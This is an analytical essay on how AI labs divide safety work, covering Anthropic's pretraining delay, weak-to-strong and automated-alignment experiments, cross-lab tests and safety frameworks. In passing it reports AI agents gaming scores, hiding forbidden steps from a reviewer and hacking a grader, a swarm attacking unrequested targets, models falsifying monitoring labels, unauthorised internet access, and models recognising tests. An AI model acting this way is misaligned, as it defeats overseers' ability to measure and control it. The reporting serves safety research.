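Amodei announced the larger delay on November 30. Anthropic had put off pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main reasons, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), were to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay, and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard.

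In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for industry-wide pacing and gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the other was the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI incident that he thought every frontier developer should treat as if it had happened to them. That incident may therefore have helped to move resources at Anthropic, even though nothing new there prompted the November decision.

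In *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Rojas (2026) reports that several other measures accompanied the delay. Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens from the same teams in recent months. It also limited internal use of one frontier model pending further testing, and promised not to use newly trained frontier models for capability research during their first 14 days. Amodei recommends that the law require at least 60 days. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that some of the security work consists of replacing other companies' software components with Anthropic's own code.

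The company also paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the pause as still in force on November 30, while Rojas's wording leaves open whether it had ended. Customers kept access to every existing model.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its nearest US rival by three months, the delay would use up nearly half of that lead. Against Chinese developers, which he puts 6 to 12 months behind at most times, it would use up between an eighth and a quarter. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic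 delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, a full six-week stop would lose as much progress as a twelve-week stop would have in 2025. But Anthropic continued smaller-scale research and development, which Amodei expects to make up some of the delay but far from all of it.

The decision also departed from the company's position in February, when it dropped its commitment to pause on its own. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan argued then that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" if competitors were "blazing ahead", Firstpost reported. Mowshowitz had read Anthropic's October share filing as a promise to slow down only if the rest of the industry did. In November the company accepted a delay without any agreement that others would do the same, although OpenAI had already slowed down by then, so the delay may have hurt its competitive position less than seemed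 likely in February.

Some readers suspected that Anthropic gave up little by delaying. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would now use its chips for the later stages of training them, as it would have done anyway. Another noted that the six weeks would end around the time the new Congress was seated, and worried that the announcement was a "fake out". Others replied that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that an employee would probably expose a sham, and that moving researchers out of capability work was itself a sacrifice.

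Archimedes' suspicion is reasonable, because outsiders can't see Anthropic's original training schedule. It is harder to apply to the staff moves, which a normal training cycle would not require. An embedded evaluator could settle much of the question by comparing the compute plan from before the decision with actual chip use in December.

Anthropic went public on November 19, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement. The rise is hard to interpret, because investors may have expected the delay to cost little, welcomed the caution or reacted to other news. But they did not punish the company that day, and the fear that they would is a common explanation for why developers won't slow down.

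### Protections for teenagers and distressed users

Harm to users of a released product led OpenAI to shift resources to different work. On August 26, 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued the company in California, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. The same day, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, which acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

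The main changes followed over the next five months:

- On September 29, 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off some features and receive a warning if OpenAI detects signs of acute distress.
- In October 2025, it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. By OpenAI's own measure, unsatisfactory answers in such conversations fell by 65% to 80%.
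- In January 2026, it began using age prediction, which estimates from a person's account and behaviour whether they are under 18 and, if so, applies stricter settings.

Families and users filed seven more lawsuits in November 2025, between the second and third of these changes. OpenAI was still adding protections a year later. Its list of safety announcements includes a community safety report and further measures for teenagers, both dated October 30, 2026.

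OpenAI described these features in some detail but not the staff time or compute they took. Product engineers, policy staff and reviewers would do much of the work. The features may also reduce use of ChatGPT, because a teenager with restricted hours spends less time on it, and an adult whom the system mistakes for a minor may leave. Unlike a training pause, this reduction lasts as long as the restrictions do.

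### Comparing the cases

The table separates OpenAI's two halts and Anthropic's two delays, since each had its own trigger.

| Case | Trigger | Resource moved | Main target | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Hugging Face breach; possible "Critical" rating for Astra | Delay, engineering time, compute for monitoring | Successor systems | Two weeks for reinforcement learning; longer for the largest run; monitoring open-ended |
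| OpenAI, September 2026 | An internal model's unauthorised internet access | Delay to training, testing and internal use | Successor systems | Until October 1 |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Incidents during cybersecurity tests | Delay to higher-risk training and tests; engineering time | Successor systems | Several weeks; longer for some environments |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | No new incident, according to Amodei | Delay; more than 100 staff | Successor systems | At least six weeks for pretraining |
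| OpenAI, from August 2025 | Lawsuits over harm to users | Product and policy work, amount unpublished | Current systems | Open-ended |

In each case with an outside trigger, the company mostly fixed the part of its business where the harm arose. The breaches involved models under test, so OpenAI and Anthropic changed how they trained and tested models. The lawsuits were about ChatGPT, so OpenAI changed ChatGPT. Much less effort went to other developers' systems or to public risks, although Anthropic's precautions for outside testers could also make tests of rivals' models safer. KSL reports that OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents.

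The lasting measures may use more resources than the pauses, which attracted the most attention. If the amount of monitored work stayed constant for a year, a 20% overhead would use as much compute as about ten weeks of that work (0.20 × 52), while the August pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks.

### Whether the companies would have acted anyway

None of these cases shows what the company would have done without the incident. Anthropic's history is a reason for caution, because the company moved a lot of effort before any of the July disclosures. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems during the freeze.

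Also in April, Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features because, it says, its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Nolan's article on the summer pauses mentions these engineers alongside measures that Anthropic took after the incidents, so crediting the incidents with everything in the article would overstate their effect.

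The spring work may also have prevented worse incidents. Anthropic tried to test this by training a model on 80 environments that its staff or monitoring had found to be open to reward hacking. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, while the same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment gives some idea of how a model might have behaved without the earlier safety work, but not of how Anthropic would have spent its staff time and compute if there had been no incidents that summer.

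OpenAI's case has a different problem, which is that several pressures coincided. The breach and the Astra results came within weeks of each other, and either alone might have been enough. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had also signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if needed. Nolan reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. The incidents prompted the letter, so they may have moved resources partly through pressure from staff. Both companies were also reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reason to appear careful.

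The same doubt applies to the protections for teenagers, because OpenAI wrote a week after the Raine lawsuit that work on them was already under way. The suit may have brought their launch forward, added features or changed little except the announcement.

Comparing these companies with a similar developer that had no incident in the same period would help, but every major AI laboratory had reported a cyber incident by August 2026, according to Axios.

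## Experiments on whether safety work carries over to later models

The controls that OpenAI and Anthropic built after their 2026 incidents will protect later models only if what the companies learned from one model still holds for the next. Much of the case for working on current systems depends on that premise, and Google DeepMind's assumption that capabilities will grow gradually is one version of it. If the premise is right, a developer that makes today's product safer is also preparing for its successor; otherwise, the two kinds of work only compete for staff and chips.

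### What would refute the premise

Suppose a training method reduces how often a current model deceives its users from 20% of test conversations to 10%. The developer can later train one copy of the successor with the method and one without, and compare how often each deceives users.

| Deception without the method | Deception with the method | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | The method carries over |
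| 20% | 19% | The method hardly carries over |
| 2% | 2% | The successor did not need the method |

In the last case, the work may have been worth doing for current customers, but it didn't make the successor safer. The comparison also can't detect new kinds of failure that nobody has written a test for, so a successor could pass every old test and still be dangerous in a way that no earlier model was.

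A safeguard can also disappear from one version to the next. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a case from autumn 2026. OpenAI protects its models against biological misuse partly by training them to refuse and partly with separate classifiers. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, turned the classifiers off and asked for help evading biological screening. Pre-release versions of GPT-6 Astra had refused such requests under these conditions, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely did. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request, and released the model on November 17.

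Versions with the full production safeguards refused throughout, so only one layer of protection failed. SecureBio's test carried over to the new model better than the trained refusals did, and repeating it allowed OpenAI to fix the problem. This evidence covers only one task and one pair of models, but a developer that expects to reuse a safeguard should still plan to test it again and sometimes repair it.

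### Weak-to-strong generalization

OpenAI's Superalignment team ran the best-known experiment on supervising later models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that RLHF works when people can tell good answers from bad ones, but that nobody could reliably judge whether a million lines of complicated code written by a superhuman model were safe to run. The team had no superhuman model to study, so it had a small model supervise a large one, with the small model standing in for humans and the large one for a superhuman model.

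The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers trained a small model on a task with correct answers and measured its accuracy. This is the weak supervisor.
2. The small model labelled a fresh set of examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers trained a large model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the best it could do. This is the strong ceiling.

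They then calculated the "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

PGR = (trained strong model − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on its labels scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 50%. A PGR of zero means the large model did no better than the small one, and 100% means it reached the ceiling despite the mistakes in the small model's labels.

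Burns and colleagues reasoned that a large student model can outperform its supervisor because it has already learned a lot about the task in its initial training, so the supervisor only has to draw that knowledge out. The risk is that the student also learns to copy the supervisor's mistakes.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute varied by a factor of ten million. On 22 standard language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was far weaker. The largest students often recovered more than half. The researchers then changed the training objective to reward the student for confidence in its own answers, even when it disagreed with the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly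 80%.

Results were worse on the other tasks. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the two models were closer in size. The team therefore tried "bootstrapping", in which a small model trains a medium one, which then trains a large one. This is the part of the experiment most similar to a developer using each generation of models to align the next. Bootstrapping helped in chess, but in preliminary trials it helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

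RLHF depends on reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot answers people will prefer. On this task, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This was the weakest result, and it came from the task that most resembles commercial alignment training. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

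Overfitting was part of the problem. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it began to reproduce the supervisor's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion mathematically. Its bounds on the student's error depend mainly on the quality of the supervisor and on the training objective. For the student to generalize well, the supervisor must be accurate on new examples and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right, and the developer must avoid training the student for too long.

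Burns and colleagues give two reasons the real problem may be harder than their version. A superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so it may copy human errors more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's. GPT-4's training data also included a great deal of human writing that shows how to do the tasks at a human level, whereas no such record exists of superhuman work.

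### From small models to a commercial one

Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team, later took part in a follow-up at Anthropic, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), which used AI agents as the researchers. The experiment used two small models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods for predicting which chat answers people prefer, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 97% within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents could submit unlimited attempts and see each score, and some of them picked out lucky runs, so the 97% may be somewhat inflated.

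The researchers next tested two of the agents' ideas, which had succeeded on chat data, on mathematics and programming problems. The best idea worked on both, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on programming, where it relied on an ability that the larger model largely lacked.

In the hardest test, the team applied one of the leading ideas to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The idea had recovered 78% of the gap between the small models, but on Sonnet 4 the score on new examples rose by only half a point, which is within the range of random variation. Wen and colleagues suspect that they adapted the idea badly, because they tried only one simple way of reading off the model's preferences. A large gain on small models can therefore disappear on a commercial one, but the model's size, its developer and the data all changed at once, so it is unclear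 which change caused the failure.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Even a method that still works on a later model adds little if that model would have improved without it. The correlations that Ren and colleagues measured between safety benchmarks and capability therefore bear on how to divide effort.

The study's capability score combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and it accounted for 71% of the variation in results among 26 chat models. The study treated a correlation below 40% as low. A negative correlation means that more capable models tend to be less safe.

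The researchers also tested Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Its scores had a correlation of 62.1% with capability and 61.5% with training compute. MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat answers, had a correlation of 78.7% with capability. A developer can therefore expect both scores to rise when it trains a larger model, whatever its safety team does. Safety effort is more likely to make a difference on problems where the correlation is low, and most of all where it is negative, because those problems get worse as models become more capable. But a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark worthwhile, since a test of something unimportant could also have one.

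These correlations may partly reflect safety effort. Developers had already trained the chat models to suit human preferences, and they may have put more work into their larger models. If so, some of the rise in scores came from that work and would stop if the work stopped. But among base models, which have not had this training, MT-Bench still had a correlation of 64.2% with capability, so much of the relationship seems to exist without preference training.

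Ren and colleagues also found it hard to guess which safety benchmarks would be independent of capability. People can argue plausibly either way about alignment, for example, but can't predict the measurements from those arguments. The researchers therefore recommend that anyone publishing a safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability. A developer could run the same check on its own models of different sizes before assigning a team to a problem.

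### AI agents against ten known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested larger models with and without a safety method, which is the comparison needed to check the premise. The study covers ten failures that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), compliance with disguised harmful requests, leaking private information and seeking power. Several of these are everyday problems in products as well as possible dangers in later systems.

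For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve an open-weight model with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five safety benchmarks. The agents shared their findings and continued for up to 48 hours.

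The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. For example, raising a model's benchmark result from 60% to 70% closes a quarter of the gap (10 / 40). They combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving only one. They disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and barred the agents from copying a stronger model's answers.

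The best methods reduced all ten failures, and the improvement extended to a benchmark the agents had never seen. It also mostly held up in Petri, an automated audit in which an AI system tries to draw out bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. But the methods did not eliminate the failures, and in comparison runs on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap.

The researchers then used the chosen methods to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains on the unseen benchmark remained. This is good evidence that a method can carry over to a larger model by repeating only the training, not the search for a method. It is weaker evidence about a later generation, which may differ in training as well as size. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model would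 normally undergo. Agents also reduced all ten failures together in models of 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, but they searched for new methods on each model, so that result provides little evidence about carry-over.

#### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The participants had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the team tested 30 ideas covering seven failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

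The contest favoured the agents, which could learn from each result, while the people had to submit a single untested plan. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck raised it somewhat. The researchers treat the result as evidence of how many promising methods agents can supply for people to refine. Five agents working for 6.4 hours at $4 an hour each cost about $130, excluding the chips, compared with up to $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

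Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results, even when each of five agents received a different one. In Wen and colleagues' earlier weak-to-strong study, by contrast, agents given different starting directions progressed faster and reached better final results than agents given none. The later agents ran on a newer model and began with a shared literature survey, and either change might explain the difference.

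The agents sometimes cheated. A monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), and in 26 of those cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. Others imitated a benchmark's format or hid a forbidden step from the reviewing program. None of the methods the researchers reported had been flagged. But these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

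#### One Claude model training another

The study ended with its most direct test of working across models, in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct the ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version had received some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic gives its products. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model's Petri score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

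This result is encouraging for using a current system to make its successor safer. However, the step up in capability was small, from 156 to 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure. Sonnet 5 was also optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score. That audit covered only the ten failures, so a score close to the released model's does not mean the two models were equally safe overall.

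If agents can do this kind of work cheaply, people's time is better spent elsewhere. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from generating and testing ideas to designing good measurements. On that view, a developer would assign agents the failures it can already measure in current systems and assign its researchers the vaguer problems that may matter more in later ones.

### Judging which research is worth doing

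Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models could help decide which safety problems to work on. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write proposals for safety research, many of them on questions derived from 93 real proposals in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and on which the researchers felt strongly confident. For each pair, the model has to pick the proposal the researchers preferred.

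The study estimates that human researchers would agree with the benchmark 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so even Fable 5's result is only weak evidence of any skill. Its agreement rose to 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Almost all the other models scored within the range that chance could explain, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Those two were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so a strong result on those tests does not guarantee good judgment of research proposals.

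The benchmark measures agreement with experts, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed. The experts' estimated agreement with one another was 53% before discussion and 68% afterwards for the judgments they felt strongly about. If experienced researchers disagree this much about individual projects, a developer's leaders can't be very sure that they are dividing effort well among whole fields of safety research.

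In the study of ten known failures, agents found effective methods once people had defined the problem and chosen the benchmarks. The models' results on TASTE suggest they are much less reliable at judging which research is worth doing.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain why that weakness could be dangerous. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents works with human researchers to find out how to align the next. The plan could fail because the agents sabotage the research, or because nobody finds a solution and everyone knows it. They worry most that honest agents could make systematic errors that neither the agents nor the people checking their work notice. The developer would then release the next model, or keep training it, wrongly believing it was safe.

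This is less of a danger in the study of ten failures, because it used fixed benchmarks to determine which methods worked. The danger is greater when someone has to judge whether a set of benchmarks covers everything that matters, and a company has to make that judgment before it can say that its work on a current system has prepared it for the successor.

### Whether today's models resemble later ones

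Amodei thinks studying current models now teaches researchers more about aligning dangerous systems than it did in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that slowing AI that year would have made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to learn how to align dangerous systems would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models can do these things, so researchers can observe real failures and test remedies. He believes an extra year or two of this work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

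The comparison with bacteria also raises a problem for Amodei's argument. By his account, the models of 2023 were a poor guide to those of 2026, and today's models might be a poor guide to those of three years from now. His argument depends on models having crossed a threshold, so that the deception and cheating they show now are early forms of what more capable models will do.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives some reason to doubt that progress will be so orderly. In *An Alien Mind*, he recalls that OpenAI first became confident in mid-2023 that it could scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. These models are now a growing part of the economy. If AI stays on its current path, Pachocki expects systems in the next few years to bring capability jumps at least as large and to drive more of their own development. Large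 jumps may not bring new kinds of failure, but they make it riskier to assume that old tests will be enough.

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 supports both views. As Amodei describes it, a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded them. Tests of a single chatbot could not have revealed that collective behaviour. But the attack on the grading system was a form of reward hacking, one of the ten failures that Chen and colleagues studied in models with a few billion parameters. A developer that had worked on reward hacking earlier would have been better prepared for that part of the problem.

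Some failures also appear across companies. In July 2026 Anthropic published four case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud or falsified labels used to monitor AI. If different companies' models fail in similar ways, a remedy for one is more likely to help the others, but the case studies don't test a shared remedy.

Old tests can also become less informative as models learn to recognise them. A model that behaves well because it has noticed a test could score better than its predecessor without being safer. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures did not establish that the model was reliable in all settings. It asked readers to consider that result alongside the remaining failures, the limits of its monitoring and the evidence that the model was sometimes aware of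 being tested.

Chen and colleagues suggest testing how predictable new failures are by training a forecasting model on past generations of AI systems. The model would be given only what was known about one generation and asked to predict the failures of the next. Developers already have the records needed to try this. Accurate forecasts would strengthen the case for working on current systems as preparation for later ones. If the forecasts regularly missed the most serious failures, a developer would have more reason to reserve staff and compute until it could study the successor.

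## Records of work on other developers' systems

Developers have tested rivals' models, released free safety tools, exchanged warnings and paid outside researchers. Public records usually show what a developer offered but seldom what anyone else did with it. That makes the results hard to judge, because a free tool makes another company's model safer only if someone uses it.

### Testing a rival's models

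In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and they published the results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which then powered ChatGPT. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. They wanted to see what the models might attempt in difficult situations, not to estimate how often the models would do so in ordinary use.

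OpenAI (2025) reported that Claude was strongest at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. In one test, the model's instructions contained a secret password and a simulated user tried to trick the model into revealing it. OpenAI's o3 and both Claude models scored perfectly. The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On difficult factual questions without web access, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, and their accuracy was low when they did answer. The two OpenAI models answered more often but also made up more information. In tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people it serves, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates.

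Anthropic found no serious misalignment in OpenAI's models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Anthropic rated o3 the most robust. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more readily with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions, partly because each company knew its own models much better than the other's. In the test of conflicting instructions, for example, OpenAI gave Claude prompts that human testers had found by attacking particular OpenAI models. Prompts chosen because they worked on one company's models tend to work less well on another's, so Claude's small lead over o3 in this test is weak evidence that it was safer. The automatic grader also made mistakes, and once OpenAI allowed for them, Claude did about as well as o3 in one of the jailbreak scenarios.

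The exercise seems to have confirmed OpenAI's priorities more than it changed them. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on, and before the results came out it had launched GPT-5, which improved on several of those problems. Anthropic's less conventional scenarios, such as whistleblowing, may have added more because they went beyond what OpenAI normally prioritised. OpenAI called the exercise a pilot and discussed how to make "future iterations" easier, but it did not schedule one, and it is unclear whether the companies have repeated the exercise.

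In August, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly breached its terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. The two companies still published the findings from their evaluations of each other's systems at the same time later that month.

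### Shared tools and warnings

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, the automated audit that Chen and colleagues later used to check their training methods. Anyone can use it on any language model. Anthropic first ran it on 14 leading models and found problems such as deception, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*.

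The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made Anthropic's test tool Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. This is the best evidence that organizations outside Anthropic have taken up the tool. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic gave control of Petri's development to an independent nonprofit in May 2026. Anthropic hoped that other companies would then regard the results as neutral. It did not name a rival developer that uses Petri routinely.

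Use of gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's pair of open-weight classifiers for sorting messages, is harder to trace because a developer can run the classifiers on its own computers without telling OpenAI. Even an accurate count of downloads would not show how many products the classifiers protect.

Some information is too sensitive to publish, so companies exchange it through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about ways of defeating a model's safeguards, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and dangerous capabilities. The forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. It also described legal arrangements to keep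 the exchange within antitrust law.

The Forum gave no numbers and described no specific case, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the exchange has prevented any harm. The Forum has good reason not to reveal jailbreaks that still work, but it could publish the number of warnings and how many led to a fix without helping attackers.

The exchange also leaves out many developers that might need it most. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no information about any such sharing by xAI (now SpaceXAI) or the French company Mistral, both of which received failing grades overall. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers.

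The Forum's own budget is tiny compared with its members' budgets. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) reports operating revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before. That is about 0.03% of Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's spending in 2025. The revenue figure excludes the time that members' staff spend on joint work, which could be worth more than the budget.

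### Grants and access for outside researchers

The Forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pool for outside research. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in late 2023 with several philanthropic donors, so the companies paid only part of the total. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in its second round in November 2025.

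One recipient, SecureBio, used its grant to build the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures whether a model can help solve practical problems in virus research. Safety teams at any company can use it. SecureBio later found the missing refusals in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, in autumn 2026, which led the developer to correct the model. The grant supported SecureBio but may not have made that discovery possible.

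Individual companies also run their own programmes. The table lists these alongside two of the grades from the Future of Life Institute's index. For the index, seven outside experts reviewed evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026.

| Developer | Information sharing | Existential safety | Support for outside safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | D+ | Funded four-month fellowships; usage credits, usually $1,000 |
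| OpenAI | B- | D+ | $7.5 million to the Alignment Project; usage credits of up to $1,000 |
| Google DeepMind | B- | D | Fund of $5 million to $15 million a year, according to a third-party website |
| Meta | D+ | F | No grant programme found; early access for outside evaluators |
| Z.ai | D | F | No grant programme found; open weights |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | F | No grant programme found; open weights |
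| xAI | D | F | No grant programme found |
| DeepSeek | D- | F | No grant programme found; open weights, including snapshots from training |
| Mistral | D- | F | No grant programme found; open weights |

Neither grade directly measures help for other developers. "Information sharing" covers ten indicators, most of them about openness to the public, such as whether a company publishes its chatbot's standing instructions or supports safety laws. Support for outside research is one of four indicators under "existential safety", where even the companies that give grants did badly because the reviewers thought none had a credible plan for controlling much more capable AI.

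The amounts are modest. OpenAI's $7.5 million went to a fund that the UK AI Security Institute created for independent alignment research. It would pay for seven or eight safety researchers for one year at the $1 million each assumed earlier for a frontier developer, though academics cost less. A credit of $1,000 would run one AI research agent for about 250 hours at the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues estimated, which could be enough for a small experiment but not for a large research programme.

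Outside researchers need some kinds of access to models that they can't buy. Anthropic reserves deeper access to its models for what it calls "a very limited number" of testing partnerships. DeepSeek gives everyone its weights and some snapshots saved during training, which let researchers study how a model's behaviour develops. A developer with no grant programme can therefore be more useful to some safety researchers than one that offers money, even if it released its weights for other reasons.

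### Whether good practice spreads

Amodei's race to the top depends on rivals copying safe practices that one company has shown to work. Safety frameworks are a good place to look for such copying because they are public and cover similar ground. Anthropic described its framework as the first of its kind, and by the end of 2025 twelve companies had published a framework.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance (who makes decisions and who checks them). Two researchers initially scored each company from 0% to 100% on every criterion, and two others reviewed the results. A firm promise earned a higher score than a statement that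 the company "may consider" something.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere 8%, the lowest score. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best of the twelve companies' provisions for each criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies had not adopted many of their competitors' better practices.

The difference was largest in governance, where the best provisions combined would have scored 75% and the median company scored 20%. OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, while no other company scored above 25% for such a committee. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for managing these risks. Other industries have used similar arrangements for decades, and they cost little compared with training a model, so difficulty or expense probably doesn't explain why rivals failed to copy them.

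None of the companies had a proper process for discovering new kinds of risk or promised to let outside evaluators publish findings without interference. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet, in which case companies had little to copy.

These scores measure what companies wrote, and what they do may be better or worse. The standard is also deliberately demanding. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, so G42's score deserves some caution. Because the study mostly compares companies at one time, it shows how far practices had spread but not how quickly.

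The study gives some support to Amodei's view that a company can set an example without being in the lead. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best provision came from a company outside the five leading developers. However, a company may find it easier to make promises when its models are not yet capable enough to test them.

#### Copying, regulation and common causes

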